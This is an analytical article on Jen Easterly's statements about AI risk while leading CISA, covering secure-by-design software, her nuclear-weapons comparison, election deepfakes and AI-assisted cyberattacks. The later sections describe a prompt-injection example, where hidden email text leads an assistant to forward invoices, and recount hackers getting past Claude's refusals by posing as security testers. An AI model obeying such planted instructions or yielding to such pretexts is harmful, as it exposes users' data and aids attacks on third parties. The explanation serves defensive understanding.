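# Jen Easterly's public statements on AI risk as CISA director, 2021–2025

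## Jen Easterly, CISA and the case for secure software

Jen Easterly is an American cybersecurity official and retired Army officer who directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from July 2021 to January 2025. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals, pipelines and elections whose failure would seriously harm the country. From April 2023, Easterly warned in speeches, interviews and articles that artificial intelligence was the most powerful technology of the century and perhaps its most powerful weapon, and that its makers were repeating the software industry's neglect of security. She based the comparison on criticism she had made of software makers before she said much about AI.

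Her career up to that point was mostly military. The transcript of her confirmation hearing on 10 June 2021, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Robin Carnahan, Jen Easterly, and John C. Inglis* (2022), outlines it. She graduated from West Point, studied at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, and served more than twenty years in Army intelligence and cyber operations, where she set up the first cyber battalion and helped create US Cyber Command. She was also deputy for counterterrorism at the National Security Agency and senior director for counterterrorism at the White House. In February 2017 she joined the bank Morgan Stanley to build its cybersecurity center, and she was leading its resilience work when President Biden nominated her to lead CISA.

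### An agency that mostly persuades

Congress created CISA in November 2018. The agency protects the networks of federal civilian agencies and can issue directives to them. It advises almost everyone else, publishing warnings about the flaws that attackers are using, offering technical help to victims, and supporting the state and local officials who run elections. In August 2021 it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which federal agencies and some twenty of the largest technology companies share information about attacks as they happen, largely over the messaging service Slack.

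CISA had very little power over the private companies that own most critical infrastructure. "We are entirely a voluntary partnership agency," Easterly said in October 2022 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *Cyber Collaboration in the Age of Hybrid Warfare*. She added that she did not think the agency needed more authority at that point. On 1 November 2022 she said she had "no interest in being a regulatory agency," according to *CISA Strategic Plan for 2023-2025*, the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CISA did have regulatory power in two areas. It enforced security standards at about 3,300 chemical facilities, and under a law of March 2022 it was writing rules that would require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. Easterly expected the rules to take about two years.

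Easterly was open to mandatory standards. A month before her confirmation hearing, a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock up a victim's systems and demand payment) had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. When Senator Josh Hawley asked at the hearing whether the government should require more of such companies, she replied that "voluntary standards are probably not getting the job done" and that some of them should probably become mandatory. Her two positions are consistent only if someone other than CISA imposes the requirements. She could later tell manufacturers what they ought to do, but Congress, the regulators or the government's own buyers would have to make them do it.

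### The Carnegie Mellon speech

In February 2023 Easterly and Eric Goldstein, the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, published *Stop Passing the Buck on Cybersecurity* in *Foreign Affairs*. On 27 February Easterly made the argument at full length in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The title of the prepared text, *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the American car industry. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that she invoked Nader's campaign directly.

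She began with the Chinese balloon that an American fighter had shot down off South Carolina that month. The whole country had watched the balloon, she said, while hardly anyone noticed Chinese hackers breaking into American networks every day. She called those intrusions "a symptom, rather than a cause" and blamed unsafe technology products. Software makers ship products with vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers exploit to get in.

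Easterly attributed the public's tolerance of insecure software to the "normalization of deviance," a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Vaughan described people at work who grow so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer see themselves as breaking them. Easterly said the public had come to accept products with hundreds or thousands of defects, a security burden that fell on consumers and small organizations, security staff without the standing to change what their employers buy, and intrusions that victims never report. She cited "Patch Tuesday," the day each month when Microsoft issues its security fixes, as a sign of how normal insecure software had become.

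She combined this with the safety researcher Richard Cook's idea of an "accident boundary," the level of risk beyond which an organization has an accident. A company can move back from the boundary by training its staff to spot fraudulent emails and buying security tools. But if the design of its software keeps it right at the boundary, no reasonable amount of money or training will help.

This is the boldest claim in the speech, and it differs from what a close ally had said. At the 2021 hearing Chris Inglis, the nominee for National Cyber Director, told the Senate committee that, as he understood it, about 85 percent of the problem would go away if customers used a second login check besides the password, installed fixes promptly and divided their networks into sealed compartments. Easterly had sounded more like Inglis four months before the Carnegie Mellon speech, when she argued at the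 Council on Foreign Relations against shielding breached companies from penalties, because many of them had failed to patch known vulnerabilities. At Carnegie Mellon she compared blaming a company for a missed patch to the old habit of blaming drivers for every crash, and asked about the manufacturer whose product "required so many patches in the first place." The two views are partly compatible, since a maker can switch on the extra login check itself and better code needs fewer fixes, but her emphasis had moved a long way from the customer to the maker.

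A year earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) had excerpted a *Foreign Affairs* article with a similar argument, that governments and large firms should take over some of the risk carried by individuals, small businesses and local governments.

Easterly's main evidence that such a shift can work was the history of car safety. She said that for the first half of the twentieth century, people generally blamed car accidents solely on bad drivers. Today, she said, every buyer expects seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes, and nobody would agree to pay extra for them. She said software makers, by contrast, were using their customers as "crash test dummies."

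The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, criticized this analogy in *CISA Says We Need a New Cybersecurity Model*, its reply to the *Foreign Affairs* article. Easterly and Goldstein had credited safer cars to government action that compelled measures with "proven better outcomes," and the group focused on the word "proven." It objected that defending infrastructure against sophisticated attackers would not be as simple as buckling a seat belt, and that company boards would want to know whether a measure works and what it costs. The objection is fair, because hackers look for another way in when one is closed, while the laws of motion do not change in response to seat belts. The analogy supports the claim that responsibility can move from user to maker, but it does much less to show which measures a government should demand, since each measure has to be examined individually.

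### What manufacturers and government should do

Easterly set out three principles for manufacturers. First, manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security, so that the burden never falls on the customer alone. Second, they should practice "radical transparency" about their products' weaknesses and accept accountability for them. Third, their leaders should explicitly commit to making safe products and publish a plan for doing so.

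The products she had in mind were *secure by design* and *secure by default*. *Secure by design* means that a manufacturer builds security into a product from the start and takes responsibility for its customers' security. Her examples were safer programming languages, careful coding practices and an open policy for handling reports of flaws. *Secure by default* means that the protections are switched on when the product arrives, at no extra cost. Her examples were features that check a user's identity, record signs of intrusion and control access to sensitive information, which many sellers were offering only as paid extras.

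Her figures on multifactor authentication, the second login check that Inglis had also recommended, show what a default can do. Apple had made it the default and said that 95 percent of its iCloud users had it on. Microsoft reported about a quarter of its business customers, and Twitter fewer than 3 percent of its users. These are different kinds of customer, so the default setting can't explain the whole gap. But Google (2023), in a reply to the *Foreign Affairs* article, described the same experience. It had turned the check on for hundreds of millions of people since 2021, and it believed that merely offering the option would have failed. Google said of the article as a whole, "frankly, we agree," though it had little to lose by agreeing because it had already made these investments. It also asked for international coordination so that governments would not impose conflicting requirements.

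The transparency principle addresses the problem that most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. Sellers therefore compete on price, features and speed to market, which buyers can see. Easterly praised Microsoft and Twitter for publishing their poor numbers, and wanted buyers to demand such information before signing a contract. She cited the file-storage company Dropbox as an example, because it had rewritten its supplier contracts in 2019 to include security requirements and the right to test suppliers' systems.

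Easterly described several ways the government could push companies to make software more secure. She called its purchasing power one of the most effective, since companies that want federal contracts have to meet federal terms, and the Biden administration was already setting security requirements for the software it bought. She also wanted Congress to stop manufacturers from disclaiming all liability in their contracts and to set higher standards of care for software in certain critical infrastructure. Companies that developed their products securely would get a "safe harbor" protecting them from legal claims. She said regulation had helped make cars safer but was "not a panacea," which was milder than her language about compulsion in *Foreign Affairs*. In The Record's *Tech manufacturers are leaving the door open for Chinese hacking, Easterly warns*, Jonathan Greig noted that it was unclear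 how anyone would enforce these measures. CISA could not do so alone, but it could publish guidance and praise companies that behaved well.

### Memory safety, a worked example

The best answer to the demand for proven outcomes was to change programming languages. Easterly said this eliminates "memory safety" flaws, a single class that makes up about two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities.

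A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells. C and C++, the old languages behind much of the world's basic software, let a program write to a cell without checking that the cell was set aside for that data. Suppose a program sets aside 16 cells for a user's name but copies in input of any length. If an attacker sends 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite neighboring cells. If those cells hold the address of the next instruction, the attacker can replace it and take control of the program. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Java, Python and Go check such accesses while the program runs and halt it when one goes out of bounds. Rust, a newer language, rules out many memory errors before the program can run and checks for others as it runs.

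Easterly cited Google's Android 13, the first version of the phone system in which most of the new code was in a memory-safe language. Google had found no memory safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code. This was the kind of measured result the Internet Security Alliance was asking for, though the Rust code was new and a lot of older C and C++ code remained around it. Replacing old code is the expensive part, and Easterly asked universities to build better tools for it. She also asked them to teach C and C++ as dangerous languages and to require computer science students to take a security course. Only one of the top twenty American undergraduate programs had that requirement. She hoped that memory safety vulnerabilities would be almost extinct by 2030.

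Switching to memory-safe languages would not remove the remaining third of vulnerabilities, some of which are severe. Log4Shell, the flaw that set off a government-wide emergency effort led by Easterly in December 2021, was in a logging tool written in Java. Attackers could trick the tool into fetching and running their code without exploiting a memory error. Memory safety is therefore strong evidence that software makers can remove a whole class of flaws at the source, but weaker evidence that they can make software safe.

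### Statements on AI before 2023

The prepared text of Easterly's Carnegie Mellon speech, which she gave three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not mention AI. She said almost nothing about it in her earlier appearances. It did not come up in the oral part of the 2021 confirmation hearing, where senators asked her about ransomware, elections, disinformation and the shortage of skilled staff. Her foreword to the *Strategic Plan 2023–2025*, which CISA (2022) published that September, does not mention AI, and the plan's survey of current risks refers only to "new and emerging technologies." In her talk at CSIS that November, she called for products that were secure by design and by default but did not mention AI.

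The one substantive remark dates from October 2022, when Easterly told the Council on Foreign Relations she feared that the West would lose the contest for technological innovation to China if it did not invest enough, "whether that's artificial intelligence, or 6G, or biotech." She also mentioned smart cities and a secure internet. AI was one item in this list, and the danger she described was that a rival with different values might get ahead in it. She did not discuss what an AI system might do or how someone might use one.

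Easterly's public record on AI risk effectively begins in spring 2023. CISA's planning documents changed at about the same time. The agency's *FY2024-2026 Cybersecurity Strategic Plan*, published in August 2023, mentions AI by name in the same passage as the complaint about unsafe technology products.

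## The claim that AI is the century's most powerful technology and weapon

Easterly first compared AI with nuclear weapons in a talk to journalists on a fellowship on 3 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023), she called nuclear weapons "arguably" the most powerful technology of the last century and AI the most powerful of this one. Governments had built the weapons and had an incentive to keep them safe. She said the incentives of the people building AI were "all about maximization of profit and business competition." More than a thousand technologists and investors had just signed a public call for a six-month pause in training AI systems. She said the call had not "land[ed] very well," but that she worried a lot about the problem behind it.

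Three days later she joined a panel on the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recorded as *Implementing the National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Answering a question about whether existing law could cope with AI, she returned to the comparison, this time adding that AI was perhaps a weapon too. Two press reports quote her differently. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, printed "these are the most powerful technology capabilities and maybe weapons in this century." The Record's *CISA director* has "[AI is] the most powerful technology capability and maybe weapon of this century," where an editor supplied the bracketed words.

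The difference matters a little because, in MeriTalk's longer version, Easterly also talked about terrorists and hostile states turning genetic engineering and biotechnology into weapons, so "these" might cover more than AI. The Record is probably right that she meant AI, since she had named it outright on 3 April and went on to say that the country lacked the laws to "implement them safely and effectively," which is how people talk about software. But the singular "weapon" makes her loose remark sound more like a considered claim than it was.

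On 5 May she gave the opening keynote on the second day of a security conference in Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt hosts Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2023). She called AI the most powerful capability of our time and then said, without her earlier "maybe," "I believe it will also be the most powerful weapon of our time." This wording appears in both VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI* and the National Law Review, which relied on Reuters. The weaker "may be" in CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the ‘most powerful weapon’* is the reporter's paraphrase.

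She repeated the claim in spring 2024, when she told an audience at the University of Virginia that AI systems were the most powerful technologies "of our century, maybe of all time," and again contrasted them with weapons that governments had safeguarded. The full discussion is in *University of Virginia Center for Politics 25th Anniversary*, from the podcast Washington AI Network.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

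Across her speeches, Easterly argued that AI is to this century what nuclear weapons were to the last. Governments held nuclear weapons and had good reason to keep them safe and unused, she said, but the companies building AI compete for profit and lack that reason. She warned that terrorists, criminals and hostile states will misuse what the companies build, so the country needs controls soon.

A nuclear warhead destroys a city by itself, while an AI system mostly does harm by helping a person make or use another weapon. At Vanderbilt, Easterly gave the example of how-to guides and "auto-generated shopping lists" that would help terrorists and criminals develop cyber, chemical and biological weapons. The danger from AI therefore depends on how much it helps and how destructive the other weapon is. In spring 2023 there was no known AI-assisted attack remotely comparable to Hiroshima, so the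 claim that AI is the century's most powerful weapon was a forecast. The best defense of it is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. Giving a little help to very many people could do more harm in total than nuclear weapons that a few governments guard closely.

The history of those governments is less reassuring than Easterly suggested. At the Atlantic Council she said there had been "no incentive to use" nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945, when no other country could retaliate. The disincentive she described came later. Governments' strong interest in safety did not prevent accidents either. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, releasing two hydrogen bombs. In 1966 another collided with a tanker plane over Palomares, Spain, and its bombs scattered plutonium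 across farmland. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The accidents also lend some support to Easterly's argument, because if governments that badly wanted to avoid a detonation came so close to one, there is less reason to trust companies with weaker motives.

She left out another reason why governments kept control of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that other countries can detect and inspect. A trained AI model is a set of computer files that anyone who gets hold of them can copy, so rules that worked for uranium may do little for AI. But training the strongest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can restrict. Easterly touched on limiting China's computing power in May 2026, more than a year after she left CISA, in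 The Long Game's *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software* (2026). She also named ways around such limits, including leaks and "distillation," in which a developer trains a lesser model on a powerful one's output. She expected America's adversaries to have the strongest hacking models within a year.

Private firms worked on nuclear weapons too. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the first American bombs, but the government owned the plutonium and decided how to use it, so Easterly's contrast with AI needed to be about control more than profit. Later events cast the most doubt on her premise about companies. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited their best models for finding software flaws to selected technology companies, security firms and infrastructure operators, though no regulation required it. Easterly told The Long Game this was "pretty incredible"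 in an industry that had always rushed to market, and that the companies' only incentive was their belief that it was right for security.

That is generous, since a company that holds back a dangerous product also protects itself from blame. Easterly also acknowledged a debate over whether the announcements were marketing. Whatever their motives, two competing companies held back a product, which her 2023 argument gave little reason to expect. A defender of that argument could reply that restraint works only until someone else catches up, and Easterly thought similar models would be widely available in nine months to a year.

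The comparison is also weak because AI can help the people under attack, whereas a warhead can only destroy things or threaten to. Easterly recognized this in 2023, when she said at Vanderbilt that she was interested in using AI to review code and to translate old programs into memory-safe languages, the remedy she had urged at Carnegie Mellon. By 2026, the use of AI for defense had become her main theme. She told The Long Game that the Chinese military hackers who broke into American infrastructure while she ran CISA had used basic defects in routers, switches and firewalls rather than exotic weapons. AI that removed such defects would close their easiest way in. She hoped that within two or three years ransomware would be "a shocking anomaly."

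Easterly had hopes for AI that nobody had for the hydrogen bomb, but she added that flaws are much easier to find than to fix, and she expected "significant disruption" along the way. Attackers can use a flaw the day a model finds it, before defenders have written a repair, tested it and got every customer to install it.

Easterly concluded that the United States had to work out its laws on AI "in the very near term." A year later, at the University of Virginia, she counted about 50 AI bills in some 34 states and hoped Congress would act so that the states did not have to act alone. She argued that waiting had already done great harm with the internet, software and social media. Lawmakers who act early, however, have to guess which harms will matter, and may guess wrong. The case for early laws can be made without the nuclear comparison, since a person who thinks AI is much less dangerous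 than a hydrogen bomb can still want rules against its misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a working AI system to do harm.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The point about defenders applies mainly to software. People can install a fix for a program within hours, while a vaccine or antidote takes far longer to develop and distribute. This makes the chemical and biological part of the Vanderbilt warning the most serious, but Easterly offered the least support for it. After listing the weapons, she said "that's not even the worst case scenario" and did not say how much a 2023 chatbot could help.

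A would-be poisoner needs more than instructions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. It later killed people with the nerve agent sarin. However, a good AI model can answer questions about why an experiment went wrong, which is practical knowledge that published instructions tend to leave out.

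Other former officials share the concern. In Executive Functions' interview *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, President Biden's former homeland security adviser discusses preparing for a world in which someone could design biological weapons with "a laptop and an AI account." The interview shows how seriously people with access to intelligence take the danger, but it doesn't measure how much AI raises the chance of an attack.

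### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

Part of Easterly's warning was tested in elections held while she was still in office. At Vanderbilt she said that one person would use AI to plan a dinner party and another to plan an attack or "to deploy shockingly realistic deep fakes" (fake images, recordings or videos). She noted that GPT-5, a stronger successor to OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be released shortly before the 2024 election. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, told the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler that Easterly had also said AI might put together an influential story in moments instead of months.

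By the autumn she sounded calmer. MeriTalk reported that at George Mason University in September 2023, she said she did not think AI would change the measures that already protected election systems, but that local officials were worried about deepfakes. In January 2024 she published an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Scott Schwab, the Kansas secretary of state, and Cait Conley, CISA's senior election adviser. Sivesind (2024) quotes a passage in which they wrote that AI "won't introduce fundamentally new risks in the 2024 election" but would intensify existing ones, and that it could threaten voter registration, voting and the reporting of results. CISA gave election officials the same message in its factsheet *Risk in Focus* and told them that experts had recommended many of the defenses for years.

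Easterly explained the reasoning at the University of Virginia. Generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request) lets an attacker collect facts about an election worker and write a convincing fraudulent email. If the worker is tricked into giving up a password, the attacker still has to pass the second login check, whether a person or AI wrote the email. "I am not as freaked out as everybody seems to be," she said. Outside government, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, had given much the same advice in *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023).

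By May 2024, when Easterly appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee, AI had become a minor item in her remarks. In *Opening Statement by CISA Director Jen Easterly*, she said that generative AI could worsen foreign efforts to undermine confidence in elections, then turned to physical threats against election officials, which she found "perhaps even more concerning." Her written testimony, *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (Easterly, 2024), mentions AI only when describing CISA's training and guidance.

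The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different things. The calm statements are mostly about election systems, such as voter rolls, voting machines and counting, while the Vanderbilt warning was about what voters might see and believe. A deepfake cannot alter a paper ballot, and Cassidy and Swenson (2024) reported that more than 97 percent of voting jurisdictions kept a paper record. Easterly also had a reason to reassure people, since an official who predicts that AI will wreck an election may damage confidence in it. Some tension remains, because she had said at Vanderbilt that "AI is different" from earlier technologies, which seems to fit poorly with the idea that it only intensifies familiar risks.

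In January 2024, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, according to the Munich Security Conference. A political operative later admitted commissioning the calls, and the Brennan Center (2024) reported that the recording cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Investigators exposed the fake quickly, but Kyle Kondik, an election analyst who shared the stage with Easterly at the University of Virginia, pointed out that exposure may come too late if a fake appears right before a vote. The Munich Security Conference describes a similar case in Slovakia, where a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the election circulated days before his party lost in an upset, though nobody knows whether the recording changed the result.

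An August Microsoft report, cited by the Atlantic Council (2024), found that many groups trying to influence the American election had gone back to simple edits and false captions because these had worked before. In early October, Easterly told the Associated Press that CISA had seen no cyber activity aimed at election systems. The day after the vote, she said the agency had no evidence of malicious activity that had materially affected the security of election infrastructure.

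Researchers came to a similar view. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* reported that the predicted worst cases, large AI-assisted disinformation campaigns and attacks on election infrastructure, did not happen. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, examined the common fears one at a time, including that AI would bring more misinformation, better misinformation and messages tailored to each voter. It compared them with research on how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people.

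Easterly predicted the election more accurately in 2024 than in her May 2023 speech. But a single election is weak evidence about later ones because the tools keep improving. The Brennan Center also argues that deepfakes wear down public trust over time, and a count of disrupted elections would miss that damage. Asked about deepfakes in May 2026, Easterly answered "lots of concern," with that year's midterm elections in mind.

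### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Cyberattacks have been a harder test of the weapon claim than elections were. When Easterly spoke at Vanderbilt, she told the student newspaper that the current threat was largely ransomware against schools, universities and cities such as Dallas. AI was not yet the main problem, but by late 2026 attackers were using it in earnest. Some of the clearest official evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has a role similar to CISA's.

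The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the years to 2027, AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems whose owners had not installed the fixes. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, went further on 3 November 2026, warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a vast scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

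Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers took software that security testers had built to test their own defenses by having AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. They ran it on cheap open models or on access that resellers had obtained illegally. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no "new or novel" weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

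This is close to what Easterly and CISA had said about elections, and it supports her complaint about insecure software better than her comparison with nuclear weapons. The atomic bomb gave its owner a power that no one had had before, while the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were familiar break-ins through fixable flaws. Faster attacks can still do a lot of damage. A company that takes a month to install a fix may be safe enough when attackers need two months to exploit the flaw, but it is vulnerable when they need a day.

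The lack of novelty may not last. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute had planted no flaw in the test network, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. A month earlier, in *Cyber chief* (2026), it had warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack that cut off power or water would be much closer to what Easterly meant by a weapon than anything the agency had found in the autumn.

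## The comparison with past software failures, and what Easterly asked of AI developers

From the spring of 2023, Easterly used the history of security flaws in ordinary software as a warning about AI. Her fullest version of the comparison is in *Adopting Artificial Intelligence with Security in Mind* (2024), a Canada School of Public Service training video for Canadian civil servants that compiles statements from November 2023. "The internet was created to move pictures of cats," she said, and its creators never meant it to be secure. In her account, the makers of software and social media then neglected security too, which was why the internet was full of malware, software full of vulnerabilities and social media full of disinformation. She said the world had to avoid "those mistakes of speed over safety" with AI.

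She had given a rougher version of this argument at a House subcommittee hearing on 27 April 2023, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA 2025* (2023). Representative Troy Carter asked about the economics of moving responsibility for security from consumers to software makers. Easterly had no economic model to offer. She talked about the adoption in 1983 of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers on the internet exchange data, and said nobody had thought about security then or since. When Carter pressed her on cost, she said she would rather pay more for a safe product than suffer a ransomware attack later. Carter agreed, but pointed out that a small extra charge can put a product out of reach for someone on a fixed income.

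Easterly's "nobody" is an exaggeration. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for designing secure systems in 1975, and universities still teach them. This helps her case, because it suggests that the industry knew how to build more secure software but had little reason to do so. She told the subcommittee that the cause was "misaligned incentives," and she made the same argument in her Carnegie Mellon speech.

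Disinformation fits Easterly's history less well than malware does. Malware often gets into a computer through a flaw that a programmer could have avoided, but someone who posts a false story on social media is using the product much as its makers intended, so better code would not stop them. Her history therefore mixes products that attackers break into with products that people use to do harm, and her statements about AI are ambiguous in the same way.

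On 27 November 2023, the day agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines on AI security, Easterly said the world had come to accept products that arrive full of vulnerabilities for consumers to patch, according to Reuters' *US Official*. "We can't live in that world with AI," she said, because it was too powerful and moving too fast.

A technical difference between AI and ordinary software supports her view. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them, but a trained model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, so there is often no faulty line to find. Her complaint about customers having to install patches applies less to AI than to routers or office software, because most people use chatbots that run on the developer's computers, and the developer can change them for everyone overnight. Developers can't do this with models whose files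 anyone can download, since they can't recall the copies.

### Is AI just software?

CISA had already made the comparison as a technical claim in an August 2023 blog post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and that its makers should start with the security practices they already had.

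For example, they say a program that opens a model file should guard against code hidden inside it, since some common file formats can run instructions as soon as they load. They also say developers should use memory-safe languages, give flaws in AI products the same kind of public identification numbers as other vulnerabilities, and include models and training data in the software's "bill of materials," a list of its components.

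Lai and Spring accepted that some problems were specific to AI. For example, an attacker can alter an image so that a car misreads the road or a security camera misses an object. They argued that such tricks matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break in through an ordinary flaw doesn't need a doctored image. This is a good reason to fix ordinary flaws first, but not evidence that fixing them will be enough.

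The measures a bank uses to protect its records are nearly enough to protect a model from theft. The developer can encrypt the file, limit who can open it and watch for unusually large transfers. The main gap is distillation, in which a rival trains another model on the first one's answers without breaking in. Lai and Spring also noted that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. They suggested restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, which a company selling a public chatbot can hardly do.

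Hidden instructions are harder to deal with. Suppose an AI assistant reads its user's email, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The assistant may forward them. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and it resembles an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop the database attack by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, with no equally firm separation between them.

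In December 2025 the NCSC warned that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection, and OpenAI wrote much the same about its own web browser that month. Careful design still limits the damage. An assistant that cannot send email without its user's approval can't forward the invoices, whatever it reads. Giving a program no more power than it needs is an old rule of security, and it supports Easterly's view that developers should think about security before they build. But the rule also makes these assistants less useful, because people buy them to act on their behalf.

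The comparison with software fails most clearly when nobody attacks the AI system. In *Scaling Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers against about thirty targets. Anthropic's model, Claude, had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers had gotten past its refusals by posing as security testers. A real tester might have made the same requests for good reasons, though one could still call Claude's compliance a flaw in the product. Under secure by design, a manufacturer is supposed to take responsibility for its customers' security, but in this case the customers were the attackers.

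Easterly tended to treat these dangers as one. In rdnewsNOW's *AI systems 'can be weaponized,' warns top U.S. cyber official* (2023), an interview with the Canadian Press news agency, she said AI systems "can be weaponized if they are not created securely," though people can weaponize a securely built system too. In the Canadian video she said her goal was to make AI harder for "threat actors" to exploit, just as CISA was trying to reduce exploitable flaws in software. But attackers can exploit an AI model simply by using it, without having to break it as they would with software.

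Lai and Spring were more careful, leaving misuse to a later post. The confusion can also affect policy. As Congress debated who should oversee the most advanced models, *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) warned that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard choices.

### The reply to the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and of Google's AI laboratory, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak about the dangers.

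Easterly replied the next day at an event held by the news outlet Axios. If the signatories really believed this, she said, "let's come together and do something about it," as VOA reported. She asked them to regulate themselves while the government worked on a legal framework, and added, "Think about what you can do to slow this down." This was reasonable to ask of the executives, who were building the technology they were warning about, but a little unfair to the academics, who had no product to slow down.

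According to Nextgov's *AI and China are 'defining challenges of our time,' CISA director says*, Easterly thought that a warning from 350 experts about the risk of extinction from AI gave people "a lot to worry about." She did not explain how AI might cause extinction. At the same event she called AI "yet another flavor of technology" that its makers had to build with security and safety from the start. That description is hard to reconcile with her remark at Vanderbilt four weeks earlier that AI was different. If AI is one more kind of technology, most of it should be covered by the lessons of past software failures, but nobody had signed a similar extinction warning about insecure software.

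Secure design does address some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It makes a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon harder to steal, and it makes training data harder to tamper with. In his joint interview with Easterly, Sami Khoury, the head of Canada's cyber center, described such tampering as a route to the "worst-case scenario," the sabotage of an AI system that people had come to rely on. Well-secured networks would also make it harder for an AI system that acted against its operators to spread. Lai and Spring seem right to call secure design a foundation for other safety measures.

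Many of the signatories, however, also feared that developers would lose control of a very capable system. A company could protect such a system perfectly against outsiders and still have trained it, by mistake, to pursue goals that nobody wanted. Secure coding practices include no test for such goals. Easterly's request to slow down came closer to addressing this fear, because it would give researchers more time to work on the problem. She did not say how much slower companies should go or who would check that they had slowed down.

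At the House hearing in April, Representative Carlos Gimenez had already raised the main objection, that America could not slow down because its adversaries would not. Easterly did not answer him on that point, but later in the hearing she told Representative Eric Swalwell that China was adopting AI with "a huge amount of regulation," and then said of the United States, "We are not." If China was willing to restrain its own companies, competition with it was less of a reason to leave American companies unregulated. But the rules China had drafted that month were largely about political control of what chatbots could say, so they were weak evidence that it would accept slower progress.

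More than three years later, in September 2026, White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had urged companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI backed the proposal. American policymakers and developers were still divided over how to make AI safer without holding back innovation.

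### Self-regulation and "smart" rules

Easterly's request for self-regulation fits poorly with what she had said about the companies five weeks earlier. In April 2023, she told Gimenez that their job was to maximize profits for shareholders, and told Swalwell that business competition, rather than safety, was driving the country into AI.

The best defense of Easterly's approach is that she had nothing faster to offer. CISA had no power to regulate AI developers, and its own rulemaking was slow. Congress passed the law on reporting cyber incidents in March 2022, and Easterly told the House subcommittee to expect the final rule in September 2025. ChatGPT was six months old when she spoke at the Axios event. In November 2023, Reuters reported, leading developers voluntarily agreed to work with governments on testing their most advanced models before release.

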